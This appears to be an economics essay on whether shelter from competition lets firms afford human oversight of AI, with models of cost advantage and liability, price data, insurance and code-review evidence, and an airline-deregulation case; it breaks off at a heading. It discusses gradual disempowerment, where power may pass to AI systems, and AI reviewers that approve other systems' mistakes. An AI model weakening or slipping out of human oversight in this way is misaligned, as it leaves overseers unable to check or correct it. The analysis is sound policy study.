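# Market power and human oversight of AI: protection from competition and the risk of concentrated control

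## What human oversight costs and what can shelter it from competition

Human oversight of an automated system means that people have the authority, information and time to monitor the system, correct it or stop it. Lawmakers and companies treat it as one of the main safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act mandates it, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the Act's idea of oversight includes the power to override or disregard a system's output. But oversight takes staff and time, and a firm without it can often charge less, so strong competition may lead firms to cut it. Protecting some firms from competition could let them afford to keep people in charge, but it may also leave power over AI in fewer hands.

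Suppose that an insurance company's AI system compares each claim with the policy and proposes to pay or refuse it, and that human reviewers examine the proposal before it takes effect. Real insurers are partway to this arrangement. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* cites a 2024–25 survey in which 84% of US health insurers used AI for sensitive work such as fraud detection and prior authorisation (the insurer's approval of a treatment in advance).

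Reviewers' wages are the most visible cost of human oversight. Travelers, a large American insurer, handled 1.5 million claims in 2025, according to Carrier Management (2026). Having a person review each claim for 20 minutes would take 500,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 280 people. At an assumed $60 an hour, that would cost $30 million a year, which is a small expense for a company of that size and equals about 0.13% of the $23 billion that Travelers paid out on claims.

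Delay can matter more. AI sometimes cuts a 30-to-60-minute task to two or three minutes, IBTimes UK reports, but a claim that then waits in a reviewer's queue loses most of that gain. Review also limits how many claims an insurer can handle. After a storm, an insurer with a fixed number of reviewers must hire more, fall behind or let claims through unread, while a rival without reviewers can settle all its claims and take on more customers. These losses depend on how a firm arranges the work. Allianz Partners cut claims processing from days to minutes and still left the decisions to people, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*.

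### How competition removes the reviewers

Market selection is the process by which firms with higher costs lose sales, shrink or close, whatever their managers intend. If one of two otherwise identical insurers dismisses the people who review its claims, it can lower its premiums and attract customers who shop on price. The other insurer must then spread its fixed costs over fewer policies. Its managers can dismiss their own reviewers, sell the company to someone who will, or let it shrink. In each case, people review a smaller share of all claims, even if nobody at either company thought the reviewers were useless.

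Economists have long compared market competition with biological evolution. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), a paper about competition among AI agents, lists the standard conditions for selection: variation, heredity and differences in how far each variant spreads. Insurers would meet these conditions if they differed in how much human review they do, kept their practices or copied those of successful rivals, and grew faster when they reviewed less. If a regulator makes all of them do the same amount of review, there is no variation to select from. The same paper describes most arguments about selection among AI systems as abstract, with little detail on when or how it will occur.

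In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to whole societies. They hold that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well partly because they needed human labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour, people could gradually lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Competition drives much of this loss. They write that companies that keep strict oversight would probably be at a serious disadvantage against companies that cede control to AI, and that those who resist the pressure will eventually give way to those who do not. AI systems can also run without rest and copy themselves for the price of computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Firms may stop training people for a task well before AI can do it.

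Hiring figures from insurance are consistent with that last prediction, though they do not isolate AI as the cause. Rodriguez (2026), in *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*, reports that postings for junior claims adjusters, the employees who investigate and settle claims, have fallen by close to 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for entry-level jobs generally. Employment in the claims adjusting industry fell about 21% in the year to May 2026. Demand for senior adjusters has held up better, but an insurer that trains few juniors now will have few people able to judge difficult claims in ten years.

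Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how much more expensive a supervised firm would be to run, and 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a sympathetic summary by a careers organisation, expresses great uncertainty about how likely the scenarios are. The simple version of the argument is also incomplete, because some oversight pays for itself. An insurer saves money when a reviewer stops a fraudulent payment, so competition will preserve that reviewer's job. But stopping a wrongful refusal costs the insurer money, unless the claimant would have sued or left. Competitive pressure should therefore be strongest against the checks that protect people outside the firm, which are the ones most people have in mind when they ask for a human in charge.

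*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to expect the pressure to grow. In its model, automating a task becomes cheaper as computing improves, but verifying the result becomes more expensive because the consequences of long tasks take time to appear and the experts who could judge them become scarce. This widening gap encourages firms to deploy AI without verification.

### Three shelters

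A firm has market power when it can hold its price above cost without losing most of its customers. Market power can yield rent, which is profit above what it takes to keep a firm's capital and staff in the business. A firm can spend some of this rent on reviewers and still survive. Here, a shelter means anything that lets a firm survive with higher costs than a rival could achieve.

A firm can shelter itself from competition by becoming dominant. An insurer, for example, may have so much claims data, such a strong brand or so many agents that new companies struggle to win its customers. The owners gain most, along with any staff on whom the managers choose to spend the extra profit. Policyholders pay higher premiums, and would-be rivals lose business they could have won on price. However, a rival with a large enough cost advantage can displace even a dominant firm.

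Governments can also shelter companies from competition by limiting the number of licences. If a state lets only five companies sell home insurance, those five can charge customers more than they could in an open market, and the applicants it turns away can't sell at all. The licence protects all five companies, including any that have no reviewers. A licence open to everyone who meets its conditions creates little extra profit, but it can require every seller to bear the cost of review, so that none gains by avoiding it.

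Competitors can also protect one another by agreeing to keep human oversight. If all the insurers in a market want to keep their human reviewers but each fears that the others will cut first, they could agree that none will cut. Competition law may forbid this unless the government grants permission, called an antitrust waiver. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which each firm gains by automating but together the firms destroy the consumer demand they all depend on. The paper is about lost sales rather than lost oversight, but in both cases every firm might do better under a common limit. Members of such an agreement would still face competition from insurers outside it, and each could still profit by quietly dismissing its reviewers. Customers who would have preferred a cheaper policy without human review would have to pay for it, and if the insurers' talks moved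 on to premiums, all customers would pay more.

### Being able to pay and having a reason to

Protection from competition can enable a firm to pay for human oversight, but it gives the firm no reason to do so, since a monopolist also profits from lower costs.

A sheltered insurer might charge $1,000 for a policy, with human review costing $20 and everything else, including a normal return to investors, costing $900. It would earn a rent of $80 per policy with reviewers and $100 without them. The insurer can keep its reviewers indefinitely without failing, but on a million policies they cost its owners $20 million a year. In a competitive market, rivals would soon pass such a saving on to customers. The sheltered insurer can keep most of it, so the temptation to cut review may be as strong as it would be under competition, or stronger.

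Travelers is not a monopolist, but it shows that a company in no danger of closing can still cut labour costs because its shareholders gain when it does. Its net income rose 26% in 2025. When the company announced that result, its chief executive, Alan Schnitzer, told analysts that the number of people in its claim call centres was down by a third and that four centres would become two, Carrier Management reports. These employees took calls rather than reviewing AI decisions, so the cut is not evidence about Travelers' oversight of AI.

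The firm needs another reason to keep its human reviewers. Its owners may value oversight enough to accept a lower profit, which works for as long as they own the firm and do not change their minds. Protection from competition helps most in this case, because it lets people act on values that would otherwise have put the firm at a disadvantage.

Liability can make errors expensive. Lawyers for policyholders argue in Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* that software tuned to optimise payouts may strengthen a claim that an insurer acted in bad faith. A class action against UnitedHealth Group alleges that an algorithm contributed to the denial of nursing-home care. The threat of liability is weaker when claimants cannot find out how the insurer decided, and many people who are denied a small claim never go to court.

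Regulation gives firms a more direct reason to keep human review. Four American states have recently written it into health insurance law, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). In Washington, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may refuse prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity, and insurers must report what share of their refusals involved AI. Iowa forbids insurers to refuse, delay or downgrade such a request based on AI alone. Laws in Georgia and Utah take effect in January 2027. In Florida, a bill to require human review of every claim denial passed the House but failed in the Senate. Unlike shelter from competition, such rules impose the cost of review on every competitor at once. An insurer that complies doesn't need profits from market power to survive, because no rival can lawfully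 undercut it by skipping review. This holds only if the rule covers all competitors and is enforced.

Customers may also prefer a company that keeps people in charge, and pay a little more for it. IBTimes UK quotes an 80-year-old patient in Florida who worries about AI deciding on treatment. Such worries give insurers a commercial motive to keep human reviewers only if customers can tell which insurers have real ones and can switch to them. Market power weakens this motive because customers with no alternative cannot leave.

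### Oversight in name only

A firm may have a reason to employ reviewers but no reason to employ good ones, and some laws allow this. An Oklahoma bill, still pending in July 2026, would require a qualified professional to review each determination. But according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions*, it would not require independent judgement or stop the professional from relying on the AI's output. An insurer could therefore comply by employing reviewers who approve the AI's output without scrutinising it.

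Such people need not be lazy. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI wears away the abilities that supervision requires. Reviewers who approve one sound proposal after another stop reading closely, a condition known as approval fatigue. They tend to accept a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. Over months, they also lose practice at the underlying task. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case in which it fails. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers train the system on reviewers' approvals, tired reviewers will teach it to produce whatever is easiest to approve.

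Their position paper relies partly on early studies and workers' own accounts. They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for its user to judge, whereas an AI agent takes actions that its user must authorise as they happen. Insurance workers give similar accounts. In one anonymous review quoted by Claims Journal (2026), a worker complains of spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI mistakes "because supervisors don’t verify anything". Unhappy employees are more likely to write such reviews, so the reviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

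Paying reviewers may not be enough to keep them attentive either. Suppose the insurer pays its reviewers for every claim that comes out right, and a reviewer would want $5 for the effort of checking a claim properly. If the AI errs on one claim in ten, checking raises the chance of payment by a tenth, so the payment must reach $50 per claim before checking is worthwhile. At one error in a thousand, it must reach $5,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) restates the finding of Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School that the pay needed to sustain effort grows in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. The paper also proposes a scheme that keeps effort above zero at a finite cost, so the problem arises when pay is based on accuracy and may not extend to every contract. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* notes that a rational manager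 may still prefer to rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures. Bonuses that do work can slow the job down. In the experiment behind *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement adds most improved the joint performance of people and AI, but participants completed fewer tasks.

People also have to work some claims themselves to stay skilled, and *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for how many. Let π be the share of claims on which the AI fails, φ the rate at which people learn from working on such claims themselves, and γ the rate at which their skill fades when they leave claims to the AI. To keep their skill constant, people must work a share γ/(φπ + γ) of all claims. If learning is ten times as fast as fading, they must work half of the claims when the AI fails on one in ten, and 91% when it fails on one in a hundred. This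 assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. If checking a correct answer teaches a tenth as much, a case the paper also considers, the 91% drops to about 48%, which is still far more work than a 20-minute look at each file.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies that an insurer could adopt: regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks, second reviewers for serious decisions, an end to output targets, and known errors planted among the claims to see whether anyone notices. Almost all of these take staff time, so effective oversight costs a firm much more than the $30 million calculated earlier. Outsiders can't tell it apart from the cheaper version.

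### Who controls the overseers

Concentration risk is the danger that a few firms or people gain control over AI that others can no longer check or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues note that debate has often focused on AI concentrating power in a small group of people, and they ask for equal attention to the possibility that power passes to the AI systems themselves. Sheltering a company from competition can reduce the second danger while adding to the first. If a single insurer held the whole market and kept excellent reviewers, people would still decide every claim, but they would all work for that company and apply its rules, and a family whose house had burned down could not switch to another insurer. The stakes are higher with frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, because many other firms and public bodies may come to depend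 on their systems. A company can also use wealth from a protected market to buy influence over the officials who are supposed to supervise it.

Four questions apply to any industry where shelter from competition might preserve oversight. Could the firm afford oversight, given what its rivals spent (means)? Did it have a reason to keep oversight when cutting it would have been profitable (motive)? Could anyone outside the firm check whether the overseers were doing their work (outside verification)? Whom did the overseers answer to (accountability)? An insurer with a secure market, a legal duty to review refusals and an inspector who tests reviewers with false claims would do well on the first three. It might still do badly on accountability if its reviewers answered only to the company, which saves money each time they reject a claim.

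## How large a cost advantage displaces a dominant firm that keeps human oversight

A dominant insurer can pay human reviewers out of the extra profit its market power brings, but only until rivals compete that profit away. A rival without reviewers has lower costs, and if the difference is large enough, it will displace the insurer despite the insurer's data, brand and agents. The size of the cost advantage needed depends mainly on how much of the insurer's cost goes to oversight and how strongly customers respond to price.

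### Arrow's drastic case

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked what an inventor could earn from a method that lowers an industry's unit cost from c to c′. Firms using the old method can still sell at c, which limits what the inventor can charge. If the monopoly price under the new method is below c, that limit no longer matters, and the inventor can collect what a monopolist using the new method would earn. Arrow called such a cost reduction "sufficiently drastic".

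The same reasoning applies when the cheaper method is to run a service without human overseers. Let c be the unit cost of a firm with oversight and c′ the unit cost of an entrant without it. The entrant has a drastic cost advantage if its monopoly price, given cost c′, is below c.

Suppose that demand is P = a − Q, where P is the price, Q is the quantity sold and a is the price at which nobody buys. The entrant, if it had the market to itself, would earn (P − c′)(a − P). This profit is highest when P lies halfway between c′ and a, so the monopoly price is (a + c′)/2. That price is at or below c when

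c − c′ ≥ a − c.

The saving from dropping oversight must be at least as large as the difference between the old firm's cost and the highest price anyone would pay.

If a = 100 and c = 60, the entrant needs c′ ≤ 20, so dropping oversight must remove at least two-thirds of the old firm's cost. (These numbers are illustrative, as are all others before the evidence on AI prices below.) The insurer in the earlier example spent $20 of its $920 on review, so dropping review would remove only about 2% of its cost.

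### How a smaller advantage can force the firm out

If the entrant's cost is 40, its monopoly price would be 70, but the firm with oversight can sell at 60, so the advantage is not drastic. Whether that firm survives depends on how the two compete. If they sell the same service and compete on price alone, the entrant can charge slightly less than 60 and take every customer.

The firm with oversight does better under quantity (Cournot) competition. Each firm decides how much to supply, and the price settles where customers buy the total. This model suits industries in which firms must commit to capacity in advance. With the demand curve above, each firm supplies one-third of (a − twice its own cost + its rival's cost). The firm with oversight therefore supplies (100 − 120 + 40)/3, or 6.7 units, and the entrant supplies 26.7, at a price of 66.7. The firm with oversight keeps 20% of sales and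 earns a profit of 44, down from 400 when it was a monopolist selling 20 units at a price of 80.

It could also dismiss its overseers and bring its own cost down to 40:

| Old firm's position | Profit with overseers | Profit without overseers | Gain from dropping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 400 | 900 | 500 |
| Rival with a cost of 40 | 44 | 400 | 356 |

Like the sheltered insurer earlier, the firm without a rival gains more money by dropping oversight than the firm with a rival does. But it can also better afford to keep its overseers, because it still earns 400 with them, while the firm with a rival gives up almost nine-tenths of its potential profit by keeping them.

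Suppose each firm must also pay a fixed cost of 100 for offices or computer systems. The monopolist with oversight still makes a profit of 300. If it keeps its overseers when a lower-cost rival enters, it loses 56 and will eventually close, even though the rival's advantage is not drastic. The entrant can then raise the price from 66.7 to 70. Customers still pay less than the 80 the monopolist charged, but no one oversees the service.

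With this fixed cost, the firm with oversight makes a loss once the entrant's cost falls below 50. That takes a saving of just over one-sixth, whereas a drastic advantage requires a saving of two-thirds. The drastic threshold is therefore the point at which no firm with oversight can survive even without fixed costs, and many would fail well before it.

Arrow instead compared a monopolist with an inventor who sells a method to a competitive industry. If competition has driven the price down to 60, customers buy 40 units, and an inventor whose method saves 20 per unit can collect 800. The monopolist gains only 500 from the same saving, because it sells fewer units and part of its new profit replaces profit it already earned. With a saving of 40, enough to be drastic, the inventor would collect 1,600 and the monopolist would gain 1,200. The difference of 400 equals the monopolist's old profit.

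A monopolist may also hesitate because dismissing the overseers could disrupt the service for a few months. It would lose a margin of 20 on every sale it missed, whereas a firm in a perfectly competitive market would lose almost nothing. Both effects reduce a sheltered firm's incentive to adopt cheaper methods, but neither is a reason to value oversight, and the disruption is temporary. Arrow used "monopoly" strictly, to mean a firm protected by barriers to entry, and he treated a firm that leads only because of a past innovation as closer to a competitive one.

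### Oversight as a share of cost

The straight-line demand curve ties the result to an arbitrary highest price. Economists often assume instead that demand has a constant elasticity ε, so that a 1% rise in price reduces sales by about ε%. If ε is greater than 1, a monopolist with cost c′ earns most at a price of c′ε/(ε − 1). The advantage is drastic when this price is no higher than c:

c′ε/(ε − 1) ≤ c, which is the same as (c − c′)/c ≥ 1/ε.

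The left side of the second inequality is the oversight share, the fraction of a firm's unit cost that goes to human oversight. An entrant without overseers has a drastic advantage when this share is at least 1/ε, which is half of the unit cost if ε is 2 and a fifth if ε is 5. The insurer that spends $20 of its $920 unit cost on review has an oversight share of 2.2%, so ε would have to be at least 46 for the entrant to have a drastic advantage. The relevant elasticity is that of the whole market. Customers may be quick to leave one insurer for another, but few people give up insurance altogether when premiums rise by 1%.

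Oversight's share of the firm's cost can grow even if the overseers' pay never changes. If the firm's unit cost is a machine cost m plus a human cost h, the oversight share is h/(m + h). When ε is 3, the threshold is one-third. With h at $0.25 and m at $1.00, the share is 20% and an entrant without overseers does not have a drastic cost advantage, though fixed costs could still drive the firm out. If m falls to $0.40, the share rises to 38%, and the entrant can charge its monopoly price of $0.60, which is below the $0.65 unit cost of the firm with oversight. The firm reaches the threshold when m falls to $0.50, or in general to (ε − 1)h.

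Cheaper machines have cut costs by 48% for the firm that keeps its overseers, from $1.25 to $0.65, but by 60% for its rival.

In this calculation, m stands for every cost except oversight. Most of an insurer's costs are claims, which cheaper AI barely affects, so oversight's share of its costs will rise slowly. The share can rise much faster where AI does almost all the work. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of a newsletter that software automatically compiles from the web, emails to subscribers and bills for. An editor who read each issue before it went out would probably be its largest expense. Fagan expects operation without any human oversight to become efficient in some such domains.

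### When liability restores the protection

An entrant without overseers will have more accidents, and if it must pay for them, its real cost is higher than m. Let λ be the additional expected accident cost per unit that the entrant bears. Its cost becomes m + λ, and its advantage is no longer drastic when

λ > h(1 − 1/ε) − m/ε.

With m at $0.40, h at $0.25 and ε at 3, the right side is about $0.033. One additional accident per 3,000 units would be enough if each accident cost the entrant $100. The amount is small because liability only has to raise the entrant's monopoly price above the old firm's cost. To remove the cost advantage entirely, λ would have to reach $0.25, the full cost of the overseers.

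The liability needed to protect oversight rises as machines get cheaper. When m is $0.10, λ must exceed $0.133, and as m approaches zero, this threshold rises to $0.167, two-thirds of the human cost. A level of liability that is sufficient today may therefore be too low in a few years.

λ includes only the costs that the entrant pays. If its accidents cause $0.10 of harm per unit but only a quarter of the victims get compensation, λ is $0.025 and the advantage remains drastic. A new company with few assets can also go bankrupt rather than pay for a large accident, which gives it an advantage over an established firm with much to lose. Compulsory liability insurance would reduce this problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare disasters, so that careless deployment does not drive out safer firms. The threshold above is a minimum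 version of that proposal. It keeps the advantage from being drastic, but a firm with high fixed costs would need a higher threshold.

### When the incumbent moves first

A dominant firm may try to secure a cheaper method before a rival can use it. Gilbert and Newbery (1982) showed that an incumbent has a stronger incentive than an outsider to invest in research, and so will patent the new method pre-emptively and keep its monopoly. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, a reply to them, points out that their proof assumes research is certain to produce an invention.

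In the linear example, suppose only one firm can hold the right to operate at a cost of 40. The incumbent tries harder to get it because it has more to lose. It earns 900 with the right and 44 if the entrant gets it, so the right is worth 856 to the incumbent. The entrant would earn 711 with the right and nothing without it. The incumbent will outbid the entrant because a monopolist earns more than two competing firms combined. Arrow's monopolist had a weaker incentive because, with no threat of entry, it could keep its old profit by doing nothing.

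This protects the monopoly but not human oversight. The incumbent would pay 856 only because it plans to run without overseers. If it planned to keep them and shelve the cheaper method, it would earn 400 with the right and 44 if the entrant got it. The right would then be worth only 356 to the incumbent, and the entrant would outbid it.

Pre-emption also depends on conditions that may not hold. When nobody knows who will succeed or when, an incumbent that brings the new method forward gives up some of its current profit, while an outsider has none to lose. Salant (1982) objected that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly assumed that firms cannot sell patents. If they can, he argued, an entrant that is better at research will always win the race and could then sell the patent to the incumbent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that in models such as Gilbert and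 Newbery's, an arbitrarily small lead is enough to deter a rival. That result depends heavily on the assumption of certainty.

The largest obstacle to keeping rivals out is that nobody can patent dismissing human reviewers. An incumbent could perhaps get exclusive use of the AI model or data that makes it practical to work without reviewers, but this would stop rivals only if no comparable model were available elsewhere.

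### What the model leaves out

The calculations assume that customers see the two services as identical and can switch between them for free. If the expense or trouble of switching means that each customer needs a discount of 10 to move to the entrant, c′ in the linear example must be 10 or less, rather than 20, for the advantage to be drastic. The same is true if customers will pay 10 more for human review and can tell which firm has it. Like liability, both add to the entrant's effective cost.

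Customers differ, however. If a quarter of them insist on human review and the rest only want a low price, the firm that keeps human oversight can survive by serving that quarter, but AI operates without oversight in the rest of the market.

*Product Innovation Incentives* finds that Arrow's ranking can reverse when the innovation is a new product that differs from the old one. In its model, customers' tastes vary along a line, and a monopolist selling the old product has a stronger incentive than an outside firm to add the new one only if the new product is of higher quality. Customers who trust human reviewers would presumably consider an unsupervised service lower in quality, so an outside firm would have at least as much reason as the monopolist to introduce it.

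The model also ignores the cost of entering the market, which can turn a commitment to oversight into a weakness. Suppose entry costs 500. If the incumbent is certain to keep its overseers, the entrant earns 711 before that cost and will enter. If the incumbent would respond by dismissing them, the entrant earns only 400 and will stay out. A promise to keep people in charge can therefore attract a competitor that may make the promise unaffordable. A legal requirement that binds both firms avoids this problem, because with both at a cost of 60, the entrant would earn only 178, less than the cost of entry.

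Finally, the illustrations hold h fixed while m falls. If AI tools help each overseer handle more cases, h will fall too. If both fall by 60%, m to $0.40 and h to $0.10, the oversight share stays at 20% and the firm is as safe from displacement as before. Its safety therefore depends on how fast AI gets cheaper compared with human checking.

### How fast machine costs are falling

The best evidence that AI prices are falling rapidly comes from the price of reaching a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running different models on science, mathematics and programming tests by multiplying the number of tokens each model used (roughly, word fragments, by which AI companies charge) by the price per token. Among the models that offered the best performance for the money, the price of a given score fell by a factor of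 five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about three a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much slower decline. In his index, which combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a margin of error from about 10% to 59%. The whole decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of it occurred in two months, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

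These estimates measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues track the lowest cost of reaching a given score, and the decline they find is almost halved when they include every model. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. A business that switches whenever a cheaper model appears will see its costs fall at closer to Gundlach's faster rate. In the example with ε at 3, the machine cost has to halve, from $1.00 to $0.50, before the advantage becomes drastic. That would take about 16 months at Zhu's rate and four or five months at Gundlach's.

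Overseers check finished work, so the price per completed task matters more than the price per token. The evidence that task prices have fallen is weaker. Zhu finds no reliable sign of a decline at constant quality, and the current version of his paper withdraws an earlier version's result on task prices. But his token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so his data cannot rule out a decline either.

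The prices businesses pay for AI models are moving in both directions. Fortune (2026) reported in September that American businesses using the spending platform Ramp paid 68 cents per million tokens, down 41% from $1.15 in March. Part of that fall probably reflects a shift to less advanced models, since the most advanced models' share of these businesses' usage dropped from about 53% to 45% between early August and September. But Google plans to double the prices of two of its Gemini 4 models on 1 December, according to the price list published by the software developer Simon Willison.

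In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while an index of spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. If nothing else had changed, this would imply an elasticity of demand (ε) above 1, as the formula for the oversight share requires. But ε cannot be estimated from these figures, because the models also improved and more firms learned to use them.

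Businesses are also giving AI longer and harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the most advanced models on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as the models grew and used more tokens for reasoning. A firm that always uses the best model may therefore see m rise. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues, however, that AI has not become more expensive relative to the people it replaces. It estimates that the leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half of the time.

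That estimate suggests how large oversight's share of the cost could become. Suppose a person would charge $100 for a task, an AI system does it for $3, and a human check takes a tenth of the time the task would have taken a person. The check then costs $10, or 77% of the $13 total. With ε at 3, any check that cost more than $1.50 would give an unsupervised rival a drastic advantage. If the task takes a person an hour, $1.50 pays for less than a minute of their time.

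An AI system that fails half of the time can't compete seriously unless someone catches its failures. At that error rate, λ is very large and checking saves more than it costs. The threat to oversight is greater for tasks that AI performs almost perfectly, where the remaining errors are rare or fall mainly on people who have no claim against the firm.

### What human review costs in practice

Software development offers the most detailed measurements of human review. Programmers usually submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer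 within a year.

The company approached the target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became less detailed. The share of changes on which reviewers left written comments fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment held steady at around half.

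The cost of the company's main AI coding tool also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At about 44 pull requests per developer, that is roughly $19 per pull request, more than ten times the earlier figure. The company does not fit the illustration in which machine costs fall while human costs stay fixed. Its human review shrank because reviewers' time was scarce, even though AI had become a larger expense.

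At the $60 an hour assumed earlier for claims reviewers, a 20-minute review would cost $20, about as much as the AI. But a developer who completes 44 pull requests in a 160-hour month still spends more than three and a half hours on each. At the same hourly rate for that time, review is only about 8% of the total cost. If AI agents produced the same changes without a developer, review would be about half the total cost. The oversight share would then exceed 1/ε for any elasticity above 2, even if the price of AI and the length of a review stayed the same.

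He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. Much of the human review may have been unnecessary, or these measures may miss the harm, since they do not cover security flaws, service failures or code that becomes difficult to maintain. Either way, managers who saw these figures would have little reason to restore human review. The study covers one company that was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending, and it does not show whether competitors influenced the decision.

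Studies of other projects differ on how much extra work AI-written code creates for each reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

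Human review is also sparse where nobody is trying to undercut a rival. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects, whose code is free for anyone to use, and found that most changes made by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. Among these changes, those by contributors with little responsibility for the code received less scrutiny than those by core members, whereas the pattern was reversed for changes made without AI. Protection from competition would help in such cases only if it also funded more reviewers.

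Whether AI can lower the cost of human checking therefore matters as much as the price of AI. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the time people need to check a result sets a limit, however fast computing becomes. They observe that people could judge the output of the first successful AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, in seconds. They also suggest that a firm that can vouch for its results may earn rents that firms selling unverified output cannot. Their argument is theoretical and does not measure how quickly verification costs are changing in any industry.

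A firm could get around the limit by letting AI do the checking, as the software company largely did. This keeps h low, but it preserves human oversight only if people can rely on the AI reviewer to send them the cases that need judgement. Catalini and his co-authors warn that AI systems tend to share blind spots, so a second system may approve the first one's mistakes and create false confidence. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers.

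## Airlines after US deregulation in 1978

In 1978 the United States stopped protecting its airlines from competition but kept its safety rules. Airlines cannot easily hide accidents, so if firms cut safety spending when rivals can undercut them, the accident records of the following years should contain signs of it.

For forty years before 1978, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly each interstate route and what they could charge, and it admitted no new major airline. The Airline Deregulation Act ended the board's control over routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and the board closed at the end of 1984. This economic deregulation removed government control over prices and entry but left in force the safety rules of a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA still licensed pilots and mechanics, certified aircraft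 and airlines, approved maintenance programmes and limited crews' working hours.

Many people still feared for safety, because the rules only set a minimum. An airline with protected routes could afford to overhaul its engines earlier and train its pilots longer than the law required, and competition might push it down to the legal minimum or even below it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) points out that how far an airline complies depends on the cost of complying, the chance that inspectors will catch a violation and the size of the penalty. Passengers cannot see a postponed repair the way they notice a missing meal. Service did seem to get worse after 1978, and the review *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) describes the worry that safety had declined as much or more.

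Critics thought safety was already declining and pointed to large fines for safety violations, as Oster and Zorn (1987) mention in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, an article from the free-market Cato Institute, quotes the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had had "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

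### Accident rates before and after

Large scheduled US airlines had 54% fewer accidents per million departures in the decade after deregulation than in the decade before, according to Rose's review. A passenger's risk of dying on a US domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

These figures do not prove that deregulation was harmless, because accident rates had been falling since the 1950s as jets replaced propeller aircraft and training, navigation and air traffic control improved. If those improvements alone would have cut the accident rate by 60%, a fall of 54% would mean that deregulation had made the rate 15% higher than it would otherwise have been.

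Rose tried to isolate the effect of deregulation by projecting the 1955–77 trend in accident rates forward. Rates after 1978 stayed close to the projection, and she could not distinguish the effect from zero. Rates in 1987–90 were slightly above the trend, but four years are too few to tell a real change from chance. The method also assumes that technology would have kept improving at the same pace, which looked doubtful by the late 1990s. The accident rate of jet airlines had barely changed since 1980, mainly because safety technology was advancing more slowly.

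If airlines had neglected maintenance, more accidents should have started with equipment failure. Rose describes a later analysis by Oster and Zorn, who found that among the established airlines, accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between the 1970s and 1979–85, while accidents of all kinds fell by 54%. However, more reliable aircraft could have produced the same result even if maintenance had become worse.

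Deregulation also affected road safety, because lower fares led some people to fly rather than drive. By one estimate, this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose considered the estimate implausibly large, but noted that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, which exceeds the number of passengers killed on US airlines in any of the previous ten years. Protecting airlines from competition can therefore cause deaths if it keeps fares high.

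### What happened to maintenance

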